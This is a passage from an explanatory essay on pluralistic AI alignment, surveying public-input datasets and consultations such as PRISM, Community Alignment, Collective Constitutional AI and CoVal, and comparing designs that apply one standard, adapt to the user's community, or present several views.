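The same problem affects PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. Its 1,500 participants talked to 21 models and rated the replies. Zhang and colleagues used PRISM's replies to try to train models towards each set of values, with another model choosing the reply that best fitted the values. The fine-tuned models did little better than chance against the originals, but those trained on deliberately varied replies won roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The same AI judge labelled the replies and decided the final test, so these figures are better evidence of how much can be learned from a set of replies than of whether people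 would be satisfied with the result.

Zhang's team, most of them at Meta, then used varied replies to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1 per cent in PRISM. Only one person judged each prompt in PRISM, but at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a question before they choose an aggregation rule.

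### Asking the public for rules

Consultations on machine behaviour began before chatbots were common. In the Moral Machine, an online game, players decided what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do when it could not save everyone. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported about 40 million decisions in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). They estimated average preferences for 130 countries and sorted the countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. People in all three clusters tended to spare the young over the old, but this preference was much weaker in the Eastern cluster.

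Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose to take part, and many were young men. Critics also objected that participants had to choose which kind of person to save and could not answer that a car should ignore such differences. When a 2020 study by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered the option of treating potential victims equally, most people chose it for characteristics such as sex and age. The country clusters may therefore describe preferences that many participants would not want a car to act on.

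Later projects asked people directly what rules an AI should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) described a process for incorporating public input into a "constitution", a list of written principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers during training. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), about 1,000 Americans voted on proposed rules for a chatbot or added their own. They used Polis, a platform that groups participants by how they vote.

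The project favoured rules with support in every group and scored them by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. If 95 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B support a rule, it scores 0.19, while a rule with 60 per cent support in both scores 0.36. A rule that everyone in A wanted and everyone in B rejected would score close to zero, even if A made up 70 per cent of people. This protects B far better than a single reward function does, but it also removes rules on the subjects that divide people most. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version and performed about as well on language and mathematics.

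OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started from the Model Spec, an existing document that sets out how the company's models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers to up to 20 contentious requests by their own preferences. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

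Average agreement of 80 per cent with OpenAI's Model Spec could mean that everyone disagrees with it occasionally or that one group disagrees with it constantly. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements among them for later research. Its staff then decided which changes to adopt, partly because participants had judged single answers without considering effects such as mass political persuasion. The consultation was therefore advisory, and it excluded people who could not read English.

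The same participants also rated criteria for what an answer to each request should do or avoid, on a scale from −10 to 10. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published these ratings in two versions. The full version keeps conflicting criteria and weights each one by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average gets a weight of 10. Participants could also add their own criteria, which nobody else saw, so a criterion that one participant added and rated 10 also gets a weight of 10. If eight people rate a criterion 10 and eight rate it −10, its weight is zero, the same as if all 16 had rated it 0.

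The core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that do not conflict. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes both a wish for no moral or religious commentary and a wish for relevant Islamic context. The core version omits both and asks for a neutral tone, evidence, some simple analogies and a mention of gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants. The core version also records what a mixed international group wants a chatbot to say about Senegal, which may differ from what rural Senegalese would want.

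### Consultations since late 2025

In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a forum on AI agents backed by Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and other companies. Before giving their views, participants read balanced briefings, questioned experts and talked in small groups, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were warier of medical and financial ones unless there were safeguards, such as final approval by the user. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants in both countries preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones. They wanted users to state their own norms rather than have agents infer them from location or language. The organisers planned another forum for 2026 with more companies.

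Other consultations are broader but less informative about how a model should behave. Anthropic (2026) published the views of nearly 52,000 Americans, 64 per cent of whom feared that AI would cause job losses. This finding is useful for policy but gives little guidance on how a model should answer a question about polygyny. Anthropic is also talking to philosophers, clergy and others, and hopes these conversations might inform the constitution of its Claude models. Such people can explain the reasons behind a tradition, though they may not share the views of its ordinary members.

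### What the consultations measured

| Project | What participants judged | Kind of judgement | How the organisers combined the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | What a car should do | Personal normative belief | Average preferences for each country, then clusters |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Rules for a chatbot | Personal normative belief | Agreement multiplied across groups |
| PRISM | Replies in their own conversations | Preference | Left to users of the data |
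| Community Alignment | Four answers to a request | Preference | Left to users of the data |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | Four answers to a request | Preference | Shared disagreements with the Spec, then internal review |
| CoVal | What an answer should do or avoid | Personal normative belief | Average ratings |
| Forum on AI agents | How agents should work | Mostly personal normative beliefs, after discussion | Summary of participants' views |

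What people prefer can differ from what they consider right or acceptable. Someone might enjoy a flattering answer and still think that a chatbot should not flatter people. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 17 per cent of people found AI romantic partners acceptable but only 11 per cent would consider having one. CoVal's criteria predicted which of two new answers a participant would prefer a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Disagreement between participants partly explains why the figure is not higher, but a developer still cannot treat what people say a model should do as interchangeable with the answers they pick.

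None of the seven projects centred on normative expectations, so their results cannot show whether a community has a norm about chatbots or only a collection of private opinions. Many communities may not yet have norms on a subject this new. Organisers could cheaply check whether a norm exists by asking each participant to guess how others from the same community had answered, as in the two-step method.

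### One standard for everyone

A developer who has collected these judgements must still decide how a system should treat users from different cultures. The simplest design applies one combined standard everywhere. This works best for actions that affect other people. An AI agent negotiating between a member of A and a member of B cannot apply both communities' rules, but a published standard at least lets both sides know what to expect. A combined standard can also protect third parties. In one CoVal request, a manager wanted a legal way to avoid hiring women, and participants wanted the answer to warn him about the law and challenge his stereotype. Women applying for the job need that protection most in places where the manager's neighbours agree with him.

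The main objection is that B loses on all ten questions about manners, even though following its standard on them would harm nobody. OpenAI concedes that on some subjects no single default will satisfy everyone.

A combined standard can also become outdated. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, asks readers to imagine that researchers had built AI in 1956, aligned it with their own values and deployed it as widely as today's models. That AI would seem repressive now, and its constant use might have slowed the changes in values that have happened since.

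Freedman proposes replacing the single reward function with a "jury" of reward functions, each modelled on one person. The jury votes on several candidate answers under a stated rule. When values change, the developer asks new people a few questions and adds them to the jury, without retraining the language model. Freedman uses instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the least popular answers in turn, because adding a near-copy of an answer does not change the result. Her demonstration used simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, and the outcome depended heavily on who was on the jury and which voting rule was used.

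An explicit vote lets outsiders see who lost and argue for a different rule. However, it does not by itself protect a minority. If a jury of 70 members of A and 30 of B has only two answers to choose from, instant-runoff voting also chooses A's answer every time.

### Answers adapted to the user's community

Under the second design, the system follows the user's local standard within fixed limits. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model that suggests an evening at a bar to someone in a region that prohibits alcohol. Adapting the answer would make it more useful to that person without making answers worse for people elsewhere. Members of B would get B's answers to the ten questions without members of A losing theirs, which no way of combining the votes can achieve.

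It is hard to know which community's standard a user wants. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) warns against treating a country or language as a stand-in for culture. In its example, a population has two equal groups, and 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other choose a certain answer. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts that half of the population chooses that answer, so a test against national averages would give it a perfect score even though it is badly wrong about both groups. Current models also underestimate how much everyday norms differ between countries, so they may stereotype users and still adapt too little.

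Asking users, as the forum's participants wanted, avoids much of this. A Japanese user in Berlin can say whether she wants German or Japanese advice about tipping. But asking does not solve the problem of harmful norms, because a user may sincerely want help enforcing a caste restriction. The fixed limits are supposed to prevent the system from giving such help, and whoever sets them faces the same difficulty as managers who try to identify hypernorms. Separating information from assistance helps. A system can tell a traveller that people in a village keep castes apart, so that she understands the risks, and still refuse to make a segregated seating plan.

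Assistants that adapt to individual users could also hold them to their past views. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models this mathematically. In the model, people's values gradually adjust to changing social conditions. In each period, an assistant moves its picture of the user towards her current values by a fraction λ of the gap between them, and pulls her values back towards that picture by a fraction α of the same gap.

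If conditions change at a steady speed, and we ignore random changes and the influence of other people, the equations imply that she trails behind them by

1 + α/λ

times as far as she would without the assistant. With α at 0.3 and λ at 0.1, she falls four times as far behind. If the assistant learns faster, with λ at 0.3, she falls only twice as far behind. The worst assistant in this respect is one that influences its user strongly and rarely updates its idea of her.

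Tomašev and colleagues assume these pulls without measuring them, though they cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's views. They also count any delay in adjusting to conditions as a loss, but a delay could be valuable if, for instance, society were moving towards persecution and an assistant kept reminding its user of her earlier, kinder opinions. Still, frequent updates would reduce the risk that Tomašev and colleagues model, because a system that regularly asks people whether their views have changed is less likely to preserve a norm they have abandoned.

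### Answers that present several views

The third design leaves the disagreement visible. If a user asks whether the receiver in a trust game should repay only the amount sent or half of what he has, the system could explain both standards and who holds them. It would not have to guess the user's community, and members of both A and B would find their views in the answer. People sometimes ask for this. For a CoVal request about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, participants wanted arguments on both sides and evidence from actual trials.

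Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, object that somebody has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and that a bare list of views hides the social positions they come from. They suggest connecting views to roles, so that an answer about health care might distinguish what a clinician, an administrator and a patient's advocate each have to consider. They also deny that harmful views deserve equal treatment, so a manager who does not want to hire women should not get a balanced survey of opinions about whether women are too emotional to lead.

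A list of views can also mislead readers about how common each one is, because two views listed side by side look equally common even if 95 per cent of people hold one of them. A model makes this worse if it invents a third view for variety. Where surveys exist, they can correct these errors by showing which views people hold and how many people hold each.

The design is least useful when the system has to act. An agent that pays a restaurant bill must choose how much to tip, however well it can explain the arguments about tipping. It can ask the user first, but if she tells it to follow the local custom, it must be able to identify that custom.
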